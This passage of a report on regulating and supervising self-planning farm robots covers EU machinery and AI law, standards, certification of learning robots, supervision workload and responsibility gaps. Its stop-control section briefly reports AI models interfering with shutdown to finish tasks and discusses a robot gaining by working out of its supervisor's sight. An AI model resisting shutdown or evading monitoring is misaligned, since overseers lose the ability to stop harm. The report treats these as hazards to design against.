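The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which these duties apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply without them for up to 18 months from January 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, says the removal of machinery came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

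The Commission must carry over the rules on risk management, logging, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The list does not include the AI Act's separate duties for deployers, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system. Unless the Commission adds these duties, the grower will have no such duty under either law, though workplace law may impose one.

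In outline, an AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs an outside assessment. *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (May 2026) offers a method for deciding this because it treats a complete list of products as unfeasible. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A planner that can start a hoe could meet the second part. But if the robot needs no outside assessment, its planner is not high-risk on this route.

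The AI Act can still apply to a farm robot through its list of sensitive uses. If the grower also uses the weeding robot's cameras to rate how fast the pickers work, that use falls under the Act's rules on managing workers. The grower would have duties as a deployer from December 2027.

### The weeding robot on the EU route

Suppose the supplier wants to sell the robot in March 2027. In the first version, the supplier has frozen all the software, and we assume for now that frozen networks do not count as self-evolving. The supplier then does its own assessment of the robot. If it buys the person detector from a company that sells the detector as a separate safety component, that company needs an outside assessment unless it has followed recognised standards covering every relevant requirement.

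The supplier should include planned updates in the first risk assessment. If it foresaw a new planner every spring and dealt with the risks, installing one is not a "substantial modification". An unplanned change is substantial only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk and therefore requires certain further protection, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Whoever makes such a change must assess the robot again as its manufacturer. A grower who adds a gas burner for killing weeds and rewires the stop circuit to control it could have to do this.

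In the second version, the robot goes on learning in the field. The duties then depend on what it learns:

| Duty | Fixed software | Learns only how to weed | Also learns to recognise people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before sale | By the supplier | By the supplier | By an outside body for the recognition system |
| Hazards to assess | Use, misuse and planned updates | Also those from the intended learning | Also errors it could learn in recognising people |
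| Limits on behaviour | General safety requirements | Also the defined task and movement space | As for learning to weed |
| Records | Interventions and safety software versions, for five years | Also data on safety-related decisions, for one year | As for learning to weed |
| Explaining its plans | No specific duty | Yes, where relevant | As for learning to weed |
| New high-risk AI requirements by August 2028 | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

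The design in the middle column fits the law best. The Regulation forbids any learned change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation. A recognition system that learns in the field might get worse at detecting a kneeling person, and the supplier would have to show that this cannot happen. That is very hard to show for a neural network, so most suppliers will probably freeze the software that protects people and let only the rest learn.

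The Regulation requires the records only for showing an authority that the machine complies, so the grower cannot count on them to explain an accident.

Some software sold as fixed will also change its behaviour. A language-model planner can keep notes from one day to the next, as the models in the Artificial Analysis test did, and those notes can change how it acts even though its network stays the same. The words "behaviour or logic" are broad enough to cover this, but the Regulation does not settle whether they do.

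### What standards add

A law sets out what a company must achieve, and a standard describes an agreed way to achieve it. The recitals of the EU Machinery Regulation state that following a standard is voluntary. Companies still have a strong incentive to follow one, because once the Commission has officially listed a standard, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that chooses another solution must show in its technical file that the solution works.

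IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives asked for more time because many of the standards they needed were not ready. Their request included the rules on self-evolving control systems. The July amendment did not change the January 2027 date.

ISO 10218:2025 is the main standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second covers the finished installation, including how hard a robot may press or strike a person who shares its workspace. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as those that carry people or help them move. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, list the 2014 edition as current in September 2026, and a revision covering service robots more broadly has been in preparation. They object that the tests in these standards cover physical matters, such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot recognises when it should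 decline to act.

Three other standards deal with matters closer to a robot's own choices:

- **IEEE 7001** sets levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. At one of the middle levels, the grower could ask the robot why it had just moved the hose and get an immediate answer.
- **IEEE 7009** covers fail-safe design, meaning how a developer builds and tests the mechanisms that bring a failing system to a safe state.
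- **BS 8611** is a British guide to ethical hazards, such as deceiving users or making them too dependent on a robot. It extends ordinary risk assessment to these harms, but it is guidance and a robot cannot be certified against it.

A supplier can follow all three and still have to prove that it meets the Machinery Regulation.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

The United States does not require every robot to be approved before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards and binding rules on guarding machines and locking off power, but it has no specific standard for robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers household products and can seek recalls. In its voluntary AI risk framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology calls on organisations to compare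 residual risk with a stated tolerance but, as van Lier and colleagues note, deliberately leaves the choice of tolerance to others.

In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive enforces machinery rules from 2008, which implemented the old EU directive and have no provisions on self-evolving behaviour. Employers' general safety duties are also legally binding, but the AI principles the government issued to regulators in 2023 are guidance. Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law under its post-Brexit arrangements. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Published EU Acts*, an Assembly committee opened an inquiry into the machinery part of the Omnibus in August 2026 and has since completed it.

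In China, companies must follow national standards labelled GB, while those labelled GB/T are voluntary. The State Administration for Market Regulation enforces product rules, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the industry. The ministry's 2023 opinions on humanoid robots set development goals but are not a product law.

An international standard for humanoids, ISO 25785-1, is also in development. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright, and Eide and Holt list it as a committee draft in 2026. The older standards suit these robots poorly because cutting the power to a humanoid can make it fall on someone.

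### Approving a machine that keeps changing

EU law relies mainly on an assessment before sale, which critics consider unsuitable for a robot designed to change. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves after deployment, argues that certifying such a robot means certifying a process that can produce new behaviour. Robot safety standards assume that behaviour is fixed before deployment and offer no clear way to recertify a robot as it evolves. There is also no agreed way to audit changes the robot has learned.

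The opposing view is that the law already allows for planned change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) supports both sides. It finds that the AI Act's assessments are designed for a single point in time, which makes them a poor fit for systems that learn continuously. But the Act does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined and documented them at the first assessment, and a draft standard on quality management would let a provider treat learned changes as planned maintenance. The Machinery Regulation similarly does not count changes the manufacturer planned as substantial modifications. Under one of its assessment routes, an outside body approves the manufacturer's whole quality system, which comes close to certifying a process.

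How well this works depends on how precisely a company can describe what its robot will learn. If the company says the robot "will learn hoeing depths between one and four centimetres", an assessor can test it at both limits. A description such as "it will learn to look after the field better" would allow almost any change, which leaves the assessor with nothing to test.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose measuring the change continuously. They define

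Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

where B is the range of behaviour and conditions that the assessors approved, S(t) is the state of the robot at time t, and d is the distance between them. Suppose assessors approved stopping distances of up to 0.6 metres. A robot that stops in 0.5 metres has a Δ of zero. If it learns to drive faster and now needs 0.8 metres, Δ is 0.2 metres, and going beyond an agreed tolerance triggers a response such as narrower permissions or a new assessment.

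Eide and Holt admit that no single number describes a robot's whole state, so each site would need several substitute measurements, each with its own threshold. For example, a monitor that tracks only stopping distances will not detect the robot piling weeds beside its charger.

In *ARC*, Eide and Holt also propose limiting a robot's autonomy according to how it learns. They allow the second-highest of six autonomy levels to a robot that is frozen or receives only controlled updates, the third-highest to one that learns on site, and the fourth-highest to most robots that learn from a whole fleet. Every robot would start with provisional permission, and could lose any permission later if monitoring showed that it no longer met the conditions. To move beyond provisional status at one illustrative level, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per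 100 hours, among other conditions.

That threshold is weaker than it looks because, by the 3/n rule, even 400 hours without any intervention support only the claim that the rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours. Supporting a rate below 0.25 would take 1,200 such hours. Eide and Holt present the figures as unvalidated proposals, and their company, Wybe Labs, developed the certification scheme they recommend.

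Update controls are probably enough for a robot that learns in batches, if the supplier tests each batch before release and keeps the safety functions fixed. A robot that learns between tests also needs continuous monitoring and tighter operating limits, whatever its certificate covers, because nobody has checked the version in use.

The robot's surroundings can also change while its software stays the same. Eide and Holt treat this as a separate problem, because the robot may be working exactly as approved in a place the approval no longer fits. When the grower sows clover between the rows in July, the rules on modification do not apply, because nobody has modified the robot. The grower should therefore ask the supplier to state in the instructions which crops, ground cover and seasons it tested the robot in.

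## Supervising a robot that makes its own plans

A robot that has passed its tests and complies with the law can still set itself a subgoal that nobody foresaw, and its supervisor may then be the only person able to prevent harm. The supervisor's options depend on when the robot involves them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats this as a design decision, separate from the system's capability. The paper covers software agents and ranks them by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. By its definition, even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

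### Four ways to supervise

The grower with the weeding robot has four main options:

| Mode | What the supervisor sees | Time to react | Harms most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One proposed action and a picture of the scene | Unlimited, because the robot waits | Harmless steps that are dangerous together |
| Approving the plan | The list of steps before work starts | Unlimited, but only before the start | Careless execution, and changes in the field after approval |
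| Watching, with power to intervene | Live video, a map and alerts | Seconds | Sudden harms, and mistakes that look like normal work |
| Reviewing afterwards | Logs and photographs | None, for harm already done | Anything quick and irreversible |

Approving each action gives the grower the most control in theory, but a robot that proposes an action every 30 seconds needs 1,200 approvals in a ten-hour day. If one proposal in 200 is harmful, the grower has to find six harmful proposals among 1,200, and will probably start pressing "yes" without looking. Even a careful grower might approve "drop the weeds on bare ground" and, five days later, "return to the charger" without connecting the two.

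Approving a whole plan takes much less effort than approving each step and shows how the steps fit together, but a short list hides detail. For example, "Move the hose off bed 6" looks harmless unless the plan also shows that the hose waters bed 7. Tsai and colleagues point out that an earlier approval may no longer be valid when a robot returns to a job after an interruption. The robot should therefore ask for approval again whenever it adds a step or resumes work after a long break.

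A supervisor who watches the robot can respond to things no plan mentioned, but only if the harm develops slowly enough. A hoe moving at half a metre per second reaches a hand half a metre away in one second, so the cover switch and the safety filter have to protect against that. The supervisor can also miss mistakes that look like normal work, such as hoeing out clover in July, which looks just like weeding on video.

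Reviewing the robot's work afterwards is the weakest protection against injury, but it works well against slow harm. If the robot moves the hose at ten in the morning, the grower can see this in the evening's before-and-after photographs and put the hose back before the seedlings die. Someone watching live video could easily miss the few seconds when the robot moved the hose.

The grower can choose a mode for each kind of action. The robot might hoe between rows while someone watches, ask for approval before moving anything that is not a weed, and send photographs for review every evening.

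### How many robots one person can watch

Deployers usually want one person to supervise several robots. The standard estimate, fan-out, goes back to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives it as

fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor spends on it when it needs help. If each robot runs safely for 20 minutes unattended and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one supervisor can handle 20/4 + 1 = 6 robots, a number called the fan-out. While the supervisor helps one robot, the other five keep working. Helping those five takes 20 minutes, and by then the first needs help again.

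Six is an upper limit, because it leaves the supervisor no spare time and assumes that no two robots ever call at once. Real robots call at irregular times. If running times and helping times vary randomly around 20 and 4 minutes (following exponential distributions), queueing theory gives these results:

| Robots | Calls that find the supervisor busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 0.7 minutes |
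| 3 | 32% | 1.5 minutes |
| 4 | 47% | 2.6 minutes |
| 5 | 60% | 4.0 minutes |
| 6 | 72% | 5.7 minutes |

With six robots, each robot waits longer for help, on average, than the help takes. It would be more sensible to start with three, provided each robot can wait safely.

Switching between robots lowers the number further. A supervisor who turns to another robot must first work out what it was trying to do, which takes longer if the robot set its own subgoals. If this takes one minute, each interaction lasts five minutes and the formula gives 20/5 + 1 = 5. If it takes two minutes, the result is 4.3, which rounds down to four robots. Any time the supplier's remote staff spend helping a robot also counts as interaction time.

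Rare emergencies hardly change the averages, but they matter most for safety. Suppose each robot has one emergency every 200 working hours, and someone must deal with it within ten seconds. Six robots working continuously would have one about every 33 hours, and the supervisor would be busy with another robot about seven times in ten. Robots that can need a person this quickly should not share a supervisor. The original definition of neglect time also concerns performance, not safety, so a robot that weeds well for 20 minutes on its own may still be unsafe to leave for one minute.

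A low average workload can mislead a deployer. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed a single robot on four tasks and estimated that ten such robots would take up 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of one operator's time. It warns that these averages do not show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long the waits could be.

Earlier experiments gave very different limits on how many robots one person can supervise. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search task in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. For a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a calculated limit, called the fan-out, of 2.30 robots if they could plan for themselves and 1.66 if they could not. Letting a robot plan can thus reduce the attention it needs, though it also gives the supervisor more choices to check.

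*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured what supervisors lose track of as the number of drones grows. Six experienced drone pilots each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, in seven-minute sessions. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as which drones had stopped and why. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for awareness of the drones' condition fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Reported workload rose from 4.2 to 6.3 out of 10.

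But larger fleets covered more inspection points (about 198, 382 and 482, from smallest to largest), so a deployer who looked only at output would choose fifteen drones. One pilot called five drones comfortable and said he would supervise fifteen only in a simulator. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only six pilots, but the pilots also said that with a large fleet they stopped improving the plan and mostly reacted to alerts.

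### How a robot can know when to ask

A supervisor who mostly reacts to alerts depends on the robot to ask at the right moments. A language model's own confidence is a poor guide to when that is, because the model can be confidently wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, corrected for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how much confidence is enough. It works as follows:

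1. People collect n past situations and mark the right next step in each.
2. For each situation, the language model lists possible steps and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The score for that situation is 1 minus the confidence the model gave to the right step.
3. People choose an acceptable error rate, ε. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
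4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose the grower has nine past situations and accepts an error rate of 20 per cent. The model's confidence in the right step was 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.75, 0.66, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.12. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores from 0.05 to 0.88. Since (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8, the cutoff is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70. The robot therefore keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.30.

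The robot now finds a hose across bed 6. If the model gives 0.82 to "move the hose to the track" and at most 0.10 to any other option, only that option is left and the robot moves the hose. If the model gives 0.48 to moving the hose, 0.37 to hoeing around it and 0.15 to skipping the bed, the first two options are left and the robot asks the grower to choose.

The method works because a new situation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. Its score therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, in which case the right step is among the options the robot keeps. This holds even if the model's confidence figures are poor, although the robot will then ask for help more often.

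Ren and colleagues used 400 past situations, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label, and added "an option not listed here" to every list. For plans with several steps, they scored each plan by the lowest confidence the model gave to any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the old ones, an assumption that fails when the grower sows clover in July. The person must also answer correctly, the description given to the model must include the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the step. The guarantee also counts all errors equally, so an error rate of 20 per cent might consist entirely of badly placed hoses or might include starting the hoe near a hand.

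The robot also asked for help often. In 50 trials in which a robot arm sorted toy food, with a target success rate of 75 per cent, it completed 74 per cent of the tasks, compared with 38 per cent without help. To do so, it asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and in 92 per cent of trials.

Later work has reduced the number of questions. *LBAP* (2024) added a check on whether each option is feasible. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) changed the training to penalise the model when a wrong option stays on the list beside the right one. With a 95 per cent target in a simple grid world, the robot asked a question at 9.7 per cent of steps, compared with 12.7 per cent after ordinary training. With unfamiliar objects and layouts, the rate fell from 11.7 to 6 per cent, and 98.1 per cent of the plans were still correct.

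These methods suit a planner that chooses from a list, but a vision-language-action model produces a stream of movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) concluded that conformal prediction was a useful baseline for such models but that they need methods of their own. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor to estimate how far the robot's next movement would differ from an expert's. The robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers ran complete tasks at many candidate values, discarded those with too many failures to support the target, and chose the remaining value that led to the fewest requests.

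The robot met its target in 11 of 12 simulated settings. With one of the three models, average success rose from 62.8 to 72 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent when the robot asked equally often but at random moments. But that robot consulted its "expert", another trained model that always answered, at 49 per cent of its decision points. A person making half of one robot's decisions could hardly supervise a second robot. Liu and colleagues also add the expert's corrections to the robot's memory. This changes how the robot behaves, so they have to recalibrate the threshold with fresh trials each time.

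A robot that is confident but wrong will not ask for help under any of these methods, so the supervisor still has to notice some mistakes without being alerted.

### Inattention, over-trust and slow takeover

People often fail to notice such mistakes. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new destination, and the researchers then simulated the result. In three tunnels the robot got visibly stuck. In the fourth it took a wrong turn into a tunnel it had already explored and kept moving, and only a few people noticed and corrected it.

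Novices intervened earlier than experts, but afterwards the robot covered no more ground than it would have alone. The novices were as confident in their interventions as the experts, at about 7 out of 10. The comparison is rough because the expert group had only five members, but the novice results are still relevant to growers who have just bought a robot, since they are novices too.

Evidence on over-trust in robots is mixed. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire alarm in a building where a robot had just guided people to a room. All 26 participants followed the robot during the alarm, though it had just guided half of them badly. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), many people followed a family healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory, even when they suspected a malfunction, and whether the robot explained itself a little or a lot.

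By contrast, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) tested the expectation that people would watch a competent robot less closely, and found that they corrected it sooner. They waited to correct an incompetent robot until it was clearly about to fail. The difference in findings may arise because people can judge a movement they can see but have little to check a robot's advice against. If so, a grower is more likely to over-trust the robot's statement that bed 7 needs no water than the way it moves its hoe.

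Even a supervisor who gets an alert needs time to act on it. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people, mostly novices, supervised a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, while also checking pictures of objects it had detected. After an alert from a simple rule, such as the robot standing still for 12 seconds, the robot took an average of 14 seconds to start exploring properly again. The weeding robot travels 7 metres in that time. In a 2017 driving simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency.

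The same Spot experiment tested a remedy. The researchers trained a program on past missions to predict whether the robot could make progress alone and whether a person's help would be useful, and to send an alert when help seemed worthwhile. Each participant did three ten-minute sessions:

| | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
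| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Better-timed alerts therefore improved the work and made supervising easier. Recovery time fell to 11 seconds, but the drop could be due to chance. The program learned to increase the explored area, so it would not send an alert about a robot that was making good progress while doing damage. A version for farms would also have to learn from side effects.

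Practice probably also helps, since people in the study of corrections missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second. The healthcare study gives little reason to expect that fuller explanations will fix over-trust.

All these sessions were short, and supervisors probably do worse on long shifts. In 1948 Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Short shifts at the screen are therefore a sensible precaution. The grower could also have the supplier stage a harmless mistake now and then, such as sending the robot to the wrong bed, and record how often the supervisor notices.

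### A stop control people can use

A supervisor who notices a problem needs a stop control that works from wherever they are. If the grower's remote control doesn't reach the far corner of the field, the robot should stop by itself when it loses the signal. A robot that stops after one second without a signal travels about half a metre first. Weak radio coverage will then cause needless stops, which the grower should fix with a better transmitter, not a longer delay. The robot also needs stop buttons on its body for people without a remote, far enough from the hoe that nobody has to reach past it.

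The stop command must override everything else the robot is doing. It should not pass through the planner, because researchers have observed AI models interfering with attempts to shut them down in order to finish a task. Tsai and colleagues likewise assume that no task software can bypass the safety mechanism. After a stop, the robot should stay off until a named person has checked the machine and everyone near it, since a picker may have pressed the button because a hand was caught in the hoe.

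Pressing the button must also bring the robot to a safe state, which depends on what it is carrying. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot arm that stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water it was carrying tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the water's movement into account, the arm needed 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. The extra 0.14 seconds would be worthwhile if the arm were carrying hot soup with nobody in the way, but not if someone's hand were in front of it. The deployer should time the whole sequence, from the button press until the tools stop moving, with the loads the robot carries in use. Qin and colleagues also propose measuring the time between a robot's call for help and the person's intervention, which would show whether the machine or the people caused the delay.

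Finally, nobody should lose anything by using the control. Pickers who earn less when the robot blocks a row will hesitate to press the button. So will a supervisor whose bonus depends on hectares weeded, even though the supervisor may later be blamed for not pressing it. The grower should pay for the lost time and treat false alarms as a normal cost.

The robot should not lose points for being stopped or gain points for missing a stop command. If weeds pulled after a stop command is sent don't count toward its score, whether or not the robot received it, the robot gains nothing by working beyond the remote's range. It could still gain by working where nobody can see a reason to stop it, so the grower should also check where it spends its time. If nobody presses the stop button for a month, the grower should test the button from every corner of the field and ask the pickers whether they ever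 wanted to use it.

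## Assigning responsibility for choices no person made

Suppose the weeds that the robot left to dry beside its charging dock catch fire, and a picker burns her hands putting them out. The grower had approved the step "drop the weeds on bare ground", the supplier had tested the robot, and another company had trained the language model that wrote the plan, but none of them chose to put dry weeds next to a charger. Some philosophers would say that nobody is to blame for the picker's injury.

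### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which harm occurs and no person seems fairly to blame for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea for machines that learn. His argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control, meaning that they could freely choose between alternatives.
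2. If a machine goes on learning while it works, its makers and users can neither predict nor control its particular acts.
3. When one of those acts causes harm, there may therefore be nobody to blame.

The operating manual for an ordinary machine divides responsibility between the maker and the operator, because it describes what the machine will do and so lets the operator control it. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and a robot pet that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, then runs into a child. He thinks people are unlikely to give up such machines, so they will have to deal with the gap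 in responsibility.

A robot that picks its own subgoals strengthens the second premise, mainly the part about knowledge. The lift's maker could not predict where the lift would wait, but knew it would only go up and down. The weeding robot's supplier may not even know what kinds of things the robot will do. The problem also no longer depends on learning, because a planner whose network never changes can still set a subgoal that nobody foresaw. The first premise is unaffected because it concerns what blame requires of people.

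Language-model planners also weaken the second premise in one respect. Matthias stressed that nobody can read what a neural network has stored. But if a planner writes its steps in words, a supervisor can read them before the robot acts, though they do not always mention the harm.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that no one is to blame for acts that no one could predict. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose among sheep cannot tell which sheep it will bite, but is still to blame for the bite. Similarly, a grower who expects from the test log that a robot will form a new kind of subgoal about once a day knows that it will do unexpected things. The grower's blame depends on whether they could have foreseen this kind of harm and taken reasonable steps against it.

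### Can earlier decisions or shared blame fill the gap?

One reply places the blame earlier, on the decision to create or accept the risk. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. They also say that pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. By this reasoning, a grower who ignored an instruction to keep plant material away from the dock is to blame for the fire. Matthias allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate point.

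The reply works less well for a grower who followed every instruction, ran the trials and still did not think of fire, because there was no earlier fault. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that a person who sets an AI agent to work can be answerable for what it does even without being at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. The grower would then owe the picker an explanation of why the robot was free to drop weeds there. That seems right, but owing an explanation is less than being to blame, so this still leaves no one to blame.

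Baum and colleagues also offer a way to find out whose part of the work failed. The person in charge may have specified the wrong rules or inspected the results carelessly, or the system may have translated the rules badly or failed to comply with them. If the evening photographs showed a growing heap beside the charger four days in a row and the grower never looked at them, the grower failed to inspect the results and has no good excuse.

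Other replies share the blame among several people or assign it to a company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large organisations caused harms with no clear culprit long before machines could learn, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. They discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself with a safety driver at the wheel. They place some of the blame on the company, for testing unfinished software on public roads, and some on the state authorities, for allowing the tests in order to attract technology companies.

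A company can also be at fault when none of its employees is. For example, the supplier may not have assigned anyone to check whether two steps that are harmless separately could cause harm together. But if the supplier, the grower and the model's developer all took reasonable care, sharing responsibility among them does not create fault.

### Is the gap harmless, or at least tolerable?

The gap in responsibility is probably rare at present, so it may matter little for now. The recorded robot deaths mostly involve familiar dangers with well-known precautions, so investigators should be suspicious when a company says that nobody could have foreseen the danger. A heap of dry plants beside a source of heat is also a familiar danger. But blameless accidents may become more common as robots take on more varied work, and the gap could then matter more.

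Some people argue that the gap is harmless if robots make work safer overall. If robots cut injuries on a group of farms from ten a year to four, few people would prefer the ten, even if nobody was to blame for one of the four. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that totals leave out fairness and individual rights. All four injured people might be pickers, for instance, while growers take the savings. They add that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to prevent harm, and that victims may look for a scapegoat.

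In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that some responsibility gaps are tolerable. People accept that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions. They argued that society may accept robots on similar terms if it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person and sets the tolerated failure rate as low as is technically feasible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they doubt that this test can identify them. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for a robot that behaves unpredictably is the point in dispute. "As low as technically feasible" also risks leaving the decision to engineers alone, whereas courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what other doctors should have done.

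Simpson and Müller's reply is still the most convincing of these for accidents that happen even when everyone has taken proper care. As with acceptable misalignment, someone other than the supplier should set the limit in advance.

### Four kinds of gap

Much of the disagreement arises because "responsibility" has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which the fire and a similar robot run by a local council can illustrate:

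| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone fairly to blame for a wrong | Everyone involved in the fire has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to one another | The grower cannot tell the picker why the robot chose that spot |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their conduct to citizens | A council uses robots on public paths, and only its contractor knows how they work |
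| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | The grower and the supplier each assume that the other has checked the charger |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the planner explained its choice, that would help the grower answer the picker, but an explanation after the fire does not show that anyone could have predicted it. Compensation would pay for the picker's treatment but would not give her an explanation of what happened. Work on active responsibility does the most good, because it can prevent the fire. It also narrows the culpability gap, since someone who had the knowledge, power and clear duty to prevent a harm has little excuse for letting it happen.

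### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend closing all four gaps through meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it by two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies until researchers noticed that it was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weeding robot that stops for every picker during its trials might likewise be responding to their orange vests, in which case it would not stop for a child without one.

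The relevant reasons include long-term plans and values as well as immediate ones. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but doesn't follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the weeding robot could stop its hoe whenever a hand is in the way and still dry out bed 7.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one of the two requirements, so there is a responsibility gap.

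*Meaningful human control* (2021) describes the two conditions as high-level design requirements and notes that nobody had yet specified the general system properties that would put them into practice. A deployer can still turn them into questions to answer before use. For the weeding robot, the first honest answers might be these:

| Condition | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Whose reasons count, and which come first? | The safety of pickers and children, then the neighbours' property, then the grower's wish for clean beds |
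| Tracking | If one of these reasons changed, would the robot act differently? | Yes, if a person approaches the hoe; no, if seedlings depend on the hose it is about to move |
| Tracking | What covers the reasons it cannot respond to? | Approval before it moves a hose, but nothing yet for fire |
| Tracing | Who understands both the robot and the site? | Nobody: the supplier's engineer knows the planner, and the grower knows where the charger is |
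| Tracing | Does that person accept that others may hold them to account? | The grower expects the supplier to answer for any accident |
| Tracing | Can they act on what they know? | The grower can stop the robot but cannot refuse a software update |

Given these answers, the grower should not use the robot yet. The remedies are inexpensive. The engineer and the grower can walk round the site with the list of hazards until the grower understands how the planner might use each part of the site. They would probably then ban plant material near the charger. The contract can then state what each of them is responsible for and let the grower refuse updates. The grower can also change the surroundings to suit the robot, for example by locking the gates while it works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that self-driving cars are easier to keep under control in their own lanes.

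A robot's work can meet both conditions and still be wrong. If the grower knowingly sends the robot through a neighbour's seedlings, the robot may be under full human control, and the grower is plainly to blame. The conditions also don't specify how much understanding is enough, and a supplier could technically meet the tracing condition by getting the grower to sign a form.

### Blame and the nearest human

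A signature can also put blame on someone who had little real control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how the press and official inquiries explained several accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

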